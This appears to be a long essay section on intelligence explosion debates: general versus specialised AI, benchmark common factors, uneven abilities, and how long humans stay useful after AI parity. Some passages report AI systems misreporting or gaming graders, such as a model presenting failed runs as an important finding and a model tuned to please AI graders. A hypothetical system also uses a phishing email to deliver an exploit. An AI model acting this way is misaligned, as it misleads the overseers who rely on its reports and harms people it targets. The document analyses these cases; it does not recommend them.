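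Direct comparisons often favour general models. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a very large general scientific model with a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying data. The general model scored 78.14 on one protein task and 72.70 on another, while the specialist scored 2.57 and 19.79. But the general model was also larger, and its developers had rewritten the data in more fluent language, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from generality. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) similarly reports that specialist models had trouble with rare types of medical image, and that general models were a viable alternative.

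*SEAgent* (2025), which describes a system that learns to operate computer programs, reports a more complicated result. A single agent trained on all the programs together did worse than agents that each specialised in one. A new general agent was then trained on the specialists' successful attempts and practised on several programs. It beat both the first general agent and the combined performance of the specialists. In this case, at least, training specialists first helped produce a better general agent.

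A mathematical result also favours general systems. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a model which predicts text as well as possible across a mixture of tasks also matches every specialist on that specialist's own task. Avoidable error can't be negative, so if there is none across the mixture, there is none on any task within it. A specialist may have discarded distinctions that its own task didn't require, and the generalist will beat it wherever those distinctions matter. But the theorem applies to a perfect generalist. A real model has a limited size and training budget, and improving it at one task may make it worse at another.

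This history goes against parts of Hanson's argument too. A single training process produced skills in many fields, so nobody had to build thousands of language modules by hand. In nine years of AI work, Hanson had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another, but the transformer did, at least in large systems. He also thought software might need centuries to rival people. He was more accurate about hardware. He argued that good software ideas usually have to wait until computers are cheap enough to support them, and large language models needed enormous computing power. So far he has also been right that no small project would leave the rest of the world behind in weeks. Several companies sell general models built in much the same way. This is only a partial test, because Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens when somebody automates all of AI research,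 which nobody has done yet.

### The 2026 case for specialisation

Some researchers, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, think the field should stop aiming for general AI. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that even people are not general, because humans evolved to be good at what they needed to survive, and they overlook everything else. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can beat him easily.

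Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but it matters little for this debate, because solving most possible problems would be of no use to anyone, and an AI system that could do only what people can do could still do AI research.

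Goldfeder and colleagues base their argument for specialisation partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no single method is best for every possible problem. They add that a system with a fixed amount of energy can give almost none of it to each task if the number of tasks is infinite. These arguments are weak because people care about a finite number of tasks, and a system can use the same skill for many of them. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure, and can do harm when they compete for space in the model. Experiments are needed to find out how much the useful tasks have in common.

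Their case is stronger when they cite examples such as AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its design and training were aimed at that one problem. They doubt that a system which also had to fold laundry would do as well. Where a job needs several skills, they want engineers to combine the best specialists, much as Drexler proposed. They also note that many large models already send each query to specialised parts of themselves. This supports Drexler's picture less than it may seem to, because a single company usually trains and owns those parts as one model and doesn't sell them separately.

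Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system picks up new skills. They reject the word "general", but such a system would still be general AI by the definition used here, because it could learn such a wide range of tasks. Those tasks include AI research, so the system could learn to do that better than any human. If it could then help to build successors that learn faster, it would be a very good candidate for starting an intelligence explosion.

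### What specialisation would change

Labour counts the same in Ord's equation for the research loop whether it comes from a million copies of one model or from a thousand kinds of specialised system. Specialisation could still affect whether progress speeds up. An essential task that none of the systems can do would limit the whole process, and so would the time spent passing work between them. But a small specialist may need much less computing power than a general model for the same task, so the same chips could do more research. There is no general reason to think these effects would prevent an explosion.

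Whether AI progress comes from specialised or general systems has a larger effect on where an intelligence explosion happens. If progress depends on thousands of separate improvements, and companies can buy or copy one another's, the whole field is likely to accelerate together, as Hanson expects. If one improvement makes a system better at everything and its owner can keep it secret, a single company could get far ahead of the others.

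A lead of a few months also matters more when progress is fast. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, three months behind. If ability doubles every six months, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. But if the rival can copy each improvement within a week, the leader is never more than twice as capable, even at the fastest of these rates. Leaks and sales could therefore matter more than the design of the systems.

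Specialisation doesn't guarantee that many people will share control. Drexler treated the structure of the work and its ownership as separate questions, and warned that rapidly improving private tools could open wide gaps between competing groups. One company could concentrate power by owning a complete set of specialised research systems and renting out none of them, while another could spread power by building a general model and letting anybody download it.

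Even a global intelligence explosion could leave most people behind. Yudkowsky pointed out that AI systems might trade improvements freely with one another, but nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. Humans would be like people in a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment while the economies around it grow. They might still benefit as owners or customers of the new services, but their own thinking would not get faster.

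## Do AI abilities improve together or separately?

Suppose a laboratory's AI systems become vastly better at writing code and running AI experiments. Whether hospitals, courts and schools soon get much better AI too depends largely on whether gains in one ability carry over to others. If they do, an intelligence explosion that starts in AI research can produce broadly capable AI. Otherwise it produces systems that are very strong only in AI research, and Chalmers's requirement that the capacities people care about rise with the self-amplifying one may fail for most kinds of work.

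An exploratory essay, *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, describes two extremes that resemble Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views. A compact intelligence uses one method for most real problems, so an improvement in one field helps in many. An ensemble of narrow skills has to learn each new field more or less from scratch. The essay concludes that takeoff would be considerably slower for an ensemble, because each improvement helps in fewer fields. At some point, further improvement might not be worthwhile.

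The human brain has features of both a general learner and an ensemble of specialised systems. Damage to one region can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and a much rarer condition has the opposite effect. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. These facts suggest an ensemble. But in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other jobs, such as reading Braille, so the same tissue can learn very different things. A brain may have a fairly general way of learning and still end up with specialised skills.

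### Looking for a common factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a common factor, *g*. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looks for a similar factor in AI by treating 39 models from 2019 to 2025 as the people and 14 benchmarks as the tests. He points out that general intelligence in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. Models could therefore each have a hundred unrelated skills without showing a common factor as a group.

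The usual method, principal component analysis, starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, which is called the first component. This component would capture nearly all the variation if the benchmarks all measured the same thing, and little if they were unrelated. The researcher can then look for a second component in the remaining variation.

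Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. The first component captures about half of the variation. It gives positive and fairly similar weights to tests of science, mathematics, coding and game-playing, so a model that is above average on one is usually above average on the others. In random data of the same shape, the first component captures much less of the variation.

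Epoch AI found a similar result with a simpler method. It measured how closely pairs of benchmarks matched in their ranking of models, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

These numbers are strong evidence that scores rise and fall together, but they leave half of the variation unexplained. The explained half may be slightly overstated because most models have not taken most tests, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which tends to make the scores look more alike. Analyses of earlier language models disagreed on the number of factors, with some finding one and others three.

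### Why scores might rise together

A common factor can reflect something other than a common ability. In a primary school, children with bigger feet know more words because they are older, though neither trait affects the other. Release date and computing power could explain correlations between AI benchmarks in the same way. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on practically any test, so benchmarks that cover a long period will rank models similarly even if the abilities they measure have no effect on one another. Epoch AI warns that this substantially affects its correlations.

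Comparing models of about the same age reduces the problem. Lee breaks the index down by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering, 167 to 164. The best model therefore depends on the field, but these gaps are small compared with the progress all the leading models have made. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released ten months before GPT-6 Astra, scored 154.

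*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the index, like IQ, has no natural unit, so the exact sizes of these gaps don't mean much.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability has to be improved separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. The history of AI has examples of both. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, while early language models learned from loosely selected web text and beat specialised systems at one language task after another.

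The second component of the benchmark scores is weak evidence for the contingent world. Models that rank high on it are good at completing tasks on computers, but relatively weak at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. Anthropic made the five highest-ranked models, and OpenAI made the five lowest-ranked. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component is only borderline significant, though, and Epoch AI doesn't treat it as strong evidence.

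Developers' spending may be better evidence. They invest heavily in training tasks for particular industries, which would make less sense if coding practice also taught a model accountancy. But a company in a hurry might buy accountancy tasks even if coding practice did help with accountancy.

In the contingent world, an intelligence explosion could still spread to many fields. A laboratory with a million automated researchers could assign some to build training tasks for law and others for nursing. General ability would then arrive one field at a time, and each field would require money, computing power and a way to tell good work from bad. Epoch AI expects abilities of all kinds to keep improving in such a world for as long as investment funds the work.

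### Why ability is uneven

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text on a wide range of subjects, which improves many abilities at once. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. This stage works best when the grader is quick and reliable.

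A model might try a difficult mathematics problem 100 times and get it right three times. A program compares each answer with the known one in a fraction of a second. Training reinforces what the model did in the three successful attempts, and in the next round perhaps six succeed. The developer can repeat this with millions of problems, and can do much the same with code by checking whether it passes tests.

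If the task is instead to advise a hospital on whether to close a ward, the consequences take years to appear and depend on much besides the advice. The hospital can also follow only one of the 100 recommendations, so nobody will learn how the others would have turned out.

A developer can get round this by asking a person or another AI system to grade the advice immediately, but the model then learns to produce advice that the grader likes. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's November model, as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. It also seemed very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. These are impressions rather than measurements, but you would expect this pattern if training had rewarded the grader's approval on tasks where it could not reward results.

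Researchers predicted some of this unevenness. In December 2024, soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, predicted large gains from letting models compute for longer before answering, but said these gains would be hard to foresee and would differ greatly between fields.

### Does practice on checkable tasks help with other tasks?

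A direct test would take two copies of one model and give only one of them reinforcement learning, limited to mathematics and code. Experts who didn't know which copy was which would then grade both on work that has no answer key, such as a treatment plan or a negotiating strategy. Comparing commercial models is much less informative because companies change the data, model size and training tasks all at once.

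Epoch AI suggests another approach, which is to find a benchmark for something unusual and see whether scores on it follow the common factor. Outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, though, so they can't tell what counts as unusual.

Overall progress sped up when companies turned to reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This is not good evidence that gains in one ability transfer to others, because the index doesn't cover all kinds of mental work equally. Benchmarks are mostly tests that are easy to grade, and those with the greatest weight in Epoch AI's first component include several on mathematics and code. The index could therefore accelerate even if models got no better at anything else.

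Robot control is a more striking example. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model operates a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%. Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic says the improvement extends to tasks on which it never explicitly trained the model. This looks like transfer between very different tasks. But a simulator can immediately check whether the robot has picked up a cup, so this would be transfer from some checkable tasks to another.

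A model can also be weak at coding but strong overall. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall even though it was bad at software engineering. This result would be very surprising if coding skill were the main source of all the other skills.

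Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, gave Fable 5.2 work that is much harder to check. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes telling it to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which parks and waterworks local governments were planning. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Mollick concludes that the model is "almost" general AI, which he defines as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. The business plan is good evidence of breadth, but it doesn't show whether that breadth came from practice on code, from pretraining or from training on business tasks. The only way to tell whether the plan was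 any good is to see whether customers pay for the newsletter.

### Open problems and office work

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 long-standing mathematical problems, which its agents had found within weeks. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the problems range from algebra to probability, and that experts had failed to solve some of them for decades. The average solution took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by one of the company's public models. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the release covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems in one ranking, and that the model usually needed only a single prompt.

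In the same month, Epoch AI tested the leading models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. Graders used the standards that apply to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Meeting 100% would have meant that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task.

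The mistakes were obvious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in AI-written research papers.

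In November Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the employee standard. So a model can lead on the common factor and still fall short of what one particular office requires. Models can meet the standard for some kinds of work, though. Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

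A machine can settle a question that mathematicians couldn't answer for decades but can't produce a decent chart. Part of the explanation is that the two exercises use different measures of success. OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 problems, and they solved about 9% of them. That rate would be unacceptable in a research assistant, but in mathematics failures waste little except computing time, because anyone with enough expertise can check a proof regardless of how many other attempts failed. For 127 of the problems, OpenAI also supplied proofs that a computer can check. It later withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, and none of those three had such a proof.

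Nobody can check research plans quickly. If a model wrote 4,000 of them and 372 were brilliant, somebody would have to read them all, and might pick the wrong ones. Quick checking therefore helps both when a developer trains the model and when somebody uses it. The contrast between the two results is good evidence that AI creates value unevenly, but weaker evidence that the underlying abilities are equally uneven.

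### Can one number track ability?

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in late 2026 about whether a single measure could tell developers when AI was getting too capable to control. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts the next token. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

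log-perplexity, or loss = the average of −ln *p*

A lower loss means better predictions. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, so it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, which corresponds to 40%. OpenAI's model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics when its loss reached about 0.76, or 47%.

Pachocki's argument is close to Epoch AI's deep world. He thinks that pretraining creates most of a model's intelligence and that later training mainly brings out what is already there. New abilities such as conversation, step-by-step reasoning and advanced mathematics appeared as the loss fell, although nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they have better ways to understand and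 monitor AI.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

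| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length, which raised their scores by 15 to 22 points but barely changed their loss. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss but scored lower than either. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model merely to maximize its score. He preferred to combine several measures, including benchmarks that test the finished model.

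Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, so the two disagree less about the facts than about how much one number can measure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi observes that OpenAI's loss was about the same for GPT-4 and for GPT-5.2 almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training. After GPT-5.2, the loss fell steeply. Zvi also doubts that this fall caused the breakthrough in mathematics, since everything tends to improve at the same time, as in the earlier example of children's feet.

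OpenAI calculated these losses on its own internal computer code, which is another reason for caution about using this number as a measure of general intelligence. A model that predicts code better may well also reason better about medicine, but using the number this way assumes that link, which a measure of general ability should establish.

How widely an intelligence explosion would improve AI abilities probably depends on which stage of training it improves. If automated researchers found better ways to pretrain models, the gains would probably spread to many fields, because pretraining covers almost everything people write about. Pachocki thinks a rush of such discoveries is conceivable as early as 2027. If the researchers mainly found better ways to use automatic graders, the gains would be largest where such graders exist. Kaplan's figures suggest that even those gains can be fairly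 broad, since o3's score combines many benchmarks, but the figures share the index's bias towards work that is easy to grade.

### A narrow system that suddenly gains breadth

People who worry about a narrow explosion usually imagine a system that is good at something and quickly gets far better at it. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong called this a gain of aptitude. In *Another type of intelligence explosion*, he also described a gain of function, in which a system already superhuman in one field suddenly becomes able to work in others.

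Armstrong was concerned that nobody might notice when a small improvement makes a system dangerous. Suppose a system is better than any human at finding flaws in software but can't hold a conversation. After an update, it can write a passable email. It still writes worse than most office workers, so a test for superhuman writing would not detect the change. But a passable email may be enough to get an employee to open a file that exploits a flaw the system has found.

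Some readers thought this unlikely. One said that a program able to translate a thousand languages would not suddenly learn to build nuclear weapons, and that a system with no concept of people or of its own hardware could cause accidents but not defend its goals. Another asked whether going from narrow to general AI would take a hundred gradual improvements or one in the right place. Armstrong's idea depends on the answer, and he gave no mechanism for a sudden jump. One possible mechanism is the learning method discovered in Transformer's scenario, which is as efficient as a person's.

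Fable 5.2's robot-control score was more than double the previous version's, which shows that a model can improve very quickly outside its main area. Fable already had broad abilities, so it is not an example of what Armstrong described, but developers who watched only its coding scores would have missed the change.

One of Armstrong's readers proposed a simple safeguard of regularly giving every AI system easy and harder tests in many fields. A narrow system would fail nearly all of them at first, and its developers would see when it began to pass. This works only for abilities somebody has thought to test. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear when the loss falls to around 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

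## Once AI matches people at a kind of thinking, how long do people stay useful?

Regular tests could show when an AI system catches up with people at some kind of thinking. At that point, usually called parity, the system working alone does as well as a skilled person working alone. That doesn't settle whether the person is still useful, because the two can also work together. Human thinking becomes obsolete for a task only when:

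value of the result with a person's help − value without it < cost of the person

A person is obsolete when what they add isn't worth their pay and the delay while a fast machine waits for them. This can happen even if they are still slightly better than the machine. Someone much worse than the machine can still be useful by catching the few mistakes it misses.

### Where takeoff arguments need the claim

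Arguments for a fast takeoff depend on human thinking becoming obsolete soon after AI matches it, but only in AI research. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper expect that a laboratory whose AI can fully replace its human employees will be able to increase its workforce 100,000-fold. They think these systems could develop vastly superhuman successors in under a year if put to work on AI research.

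People could still limit the pace of research even if AI did nearly all the work. With full automation, a laboratory with 1,000 employees would gain the equivalent of 100 million more. But if every research plan still needed ten minutes of a person's attention, the staff could approve only about 48,000 plans in an eight-hour day, and each automated researcher would get a turn about once in 2,000 working days.

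### Why the gap might be short

Once software has a skill, it can be copied much faster than a person can learn it. Training another cardiologist as good as a hospital's best one takes more than ten years, while a company with one good automated researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow. The copies can work faster than people and around the clock, and they get cheaper every year.

AI can also keep improving after it matches people. A student's report in *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026) gives Go as an example. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human player, and less than a year later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed AlphaGo after training for three days by playing against itself, without using any human games.

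This last reason is weaker in fields where, unlike in Go, no program can check the result. A model that learns from human graders may improve more slowly once the graders can't tell a good answer from an excellent one.

People may also stay useful as checkers, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. One copy may therefore catch few of another's errors. A person who makes different mistakes could catch more of them, despite being worse at the task.

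### From $50 to 30 cents

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). At that rate, if a task costs $50 with AI today, the same as an hour of human work, it would cost about $3.85 with AI in a year and about $0.30 in two years.

Other estimates vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another, and earlier work by Epoch AI with a range from 10-fold to 1,000-fold. Here is the same $50 task at three of these rates:

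| Yearly fall in cost | At parity | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | $50 | $15.48 | $4.79 |
| 13-fold | $50 | $3.85 | $0.30 |
| 24.5-fold | $50 | $2.04 | $0.08 |

Even at the slowest rate, nobody could compete with AI on price for long. Bowden's objection that a human-level machine would be uneconomical might not hold for long either. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a machine that costs ten times as much as a person would cost the same as the person in about 11 months, and one that costs a hundred times as much would take about 22 months.

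Cheap versions also spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looked at cost relative to human work and found that progress doubled about every three months, whether it set a loose or strict limit on that ratio. But it warns that AI may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make AI look more economical than it is.

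All these figures come from tasks that someone has already defined and can grade. A benchmark question comes with the information needed to answer it, but an accountant may have to discover that an invoice is missing, work out who has it and persuade them to send it. The accountant also has to judge, without an answer key, when the books are good enough to sign.

Human checking alone can keep the cost of a job high. If a person paid $50 an hour needs 15 minutes to check the machine's work, the check costs $12.50. Two years after parity, the whole job would cost $12.80, 98% of it for the check. Making the machine cheaper would then save at most 30 cents. Dropping the check would save far more, but whether that is wise depends on how reliable the machine is, which the 13-fold estimate doesn't measure.

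### Chess after 1997

Chess has one of the longest records of what happens after AI matches people. In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. A year later, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov recalls that the match ended 3–3, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. With computers catching both players' tactical slips, Kasparov lost much of his advantage.

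In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. By Kasparov's account, people with machines beat even the strongest computers playing alone. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers. They knew less about chess than the grandmasters they beat, but they were better at directing their programs to analyze the right positions deeply.

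Mixed teams of people and chess engines were still ahead in 2014, when they won 53 games in the Freestyle Battle to 42 for engines alone, according to Kevin Kelly in *Wired*. But in a 2017 freestyle tournament on the site InfinityChess, an engine came first and the best mixed team came third.

People therefore kept helping for about 17 years after Deep Blue's victory, but by about 20 years they no longer made an obvious difference. These dates are rough, because they rest on a few tournaments with different entrants, and someone still had to choose each engine's software and hardware. The period may also have been shorter because the game was chess, where two very strong engines usually draw and nobody can improve on a move that is already correct. Research has no obvious limit of this kind, so people might remain useful there for longer.

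But chess engines improved gradually. Go programs went from first beating a professional to being far better than any human in about two years, which left little time for mixed teams to matter. The stage lasted 20 years in chess, but that is a poor basis for predicting how long it will last elsewhere.

### When a person makes the answer worse

Experiments on other tasks show the same change from help to hindrance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and compared each human-AI team with whichever partner did better alone. On average, the teams did worse, with an effect size of −0.23, which means they scored roughly a quarter of a standard deviation below the better partner. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be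 quite a bit better.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than AI alone, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the people. In one experiment on identifying birds, for example, people were right 81% of the time, AI 73% and the two together 90%. When AI was better alone, adding a person produced a loss of 0.54. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, AI 73% and the two together 69%. The designer Josh Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, concludes that people who are bad at a task are also bad at supervising it.

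A simple calculation shows how a helpful supervisor can become a harmful one without getting any worse. Let *e* be the share of answers that the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those mistakes that the person corrects, and *f* the share of right answers that the person spoils. Then:

change in accuracy = *e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

If a machine is wrong 20% of the time, a person who corrects half of its mistakes helps as long as they spoil fewer than 12.5% of its right answers. The limit falls to 5.6% if the machine is wrong 10% of the time, and to 0.5% if it is wrong 1% of the time. Very few people are disciplined enough to leave right answers alone that consistently.

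The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which often isn't true. If a machine is 99% accurate and missing a tumour is 50 times as harmful as ordering an unnecessary scan, a reviewer who catches half of the tumours the machine misses can be worth having even if they order a needless scan for up to a quarter of the other patients. People can therefore stay useful long after AI matches them in jobs where some errors are disastrous.

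Nearly all the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected predate today's language models, and in many of them a person simply accepted or overruled a recommendation. Teams of people and AI also did better at creating content than at making decisions. But people made results worse on tasks where the AI was better alone, and as AI improves, it will be better alone on more tasks. This is a reason to doubt that people and AI will remain natural partners.

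A later trial, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024, supports the same conclusion. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't, so access to the model hardly improved their diagnoses. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. However, the doctors were new to working with the model, and part of the job had been done before the test, since somebody had examined the patients and selected the relevant facts for the written cases.

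### The spanning tree paper

Some researchers in theoretical computer science now do much less of the thinking in their own papers. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects a whole network, such as the cables joining every town in a region. Computer scientists wanted a way to find one without random choices, in time proportional to the number of possible connections.

They had come very close. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois credit Karger, Klein and Tarjan with a 1995 method that achieves the goal by making random choices, and Chazelle with a 2000 method that makes no random choices but takes longer by a factor that grows extremely slowly. In 2002, Pettie and Ramachandran found a method that they proved to be as fast as possible, but they could not say how fast it was. A catalogue entry titled *Minimum Spanning Tree* still listed the problem as open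 in August 2026.

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution on 23 November. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that they said the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

Most people couldn't do that work, but it comes after the discovery, so it may help the paper's readers more than it improves the result. Another AI system that needs only a correct algorithm can use it before anyone has made it elegant. The clearer version would still help if it suggested the next idea to a person or a machine, but nobody has yet measured how often that happens.

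### Programmers and their reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company that had ordered staff to double output with AI. Developers submit code changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews. As AI came to write about 90% of these requests, their number rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled.

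Reviewers coped partly by commenting less, and approvals without comment roughly doubled. Late in the study, the company also began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval. The available measures of quality stayed about the same. Developers merged a similar share of pull requests as before, and the number they later reversed grew more slowly than the total.

Perhaps much of the human review added little. Or perhaps the damage takes longer to appear, since developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem. The company went ahead without knowing which explanation was right. An AI laboratory in a hurry could likewise stop waiting for its researchers while their judgement was still improving the results. The speed of research would then depend on machines, as takeoff arguments assume, even though people weren't yet obsolete.

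AI developers' public code shows some movement in this direction. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines projects from 224 organisations. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor. The clearest drop is among "fleet operators", whose review rate fell from about 50% at the start of 2024 to below 30%. Formal reviews are only a proxy for attention, because a programmer may study a change closely without recording a review.

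Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. Downloads did not rise in proportion either.

One simple explanation for these figures would be that AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and doesn't change other work, such as deciding what to build and testing it with users. Releases would then rise by 30% if that other work used to take about 64% of the time. The true share could be quite different, because programmers may be writing code that nobody would have bothered with before, or putting more into each release. Either way, AI has matched people at writing code without yet matching them at producing software people want.

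### Checking, choosing and explaining

In these cases, people are left mostly with checking, choosing and explaining. In mathematics, machines already do most of the checking. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs.

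A person was still needed for one check. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which the Oxford mathematician James Maynard warns that you have to make sure a Lean verification proves what you want it to prove. A person can read a theorem's statement closely even when nobody could read the proof. This kind of checking could remain necessary for a long time, but it takes very little labour.

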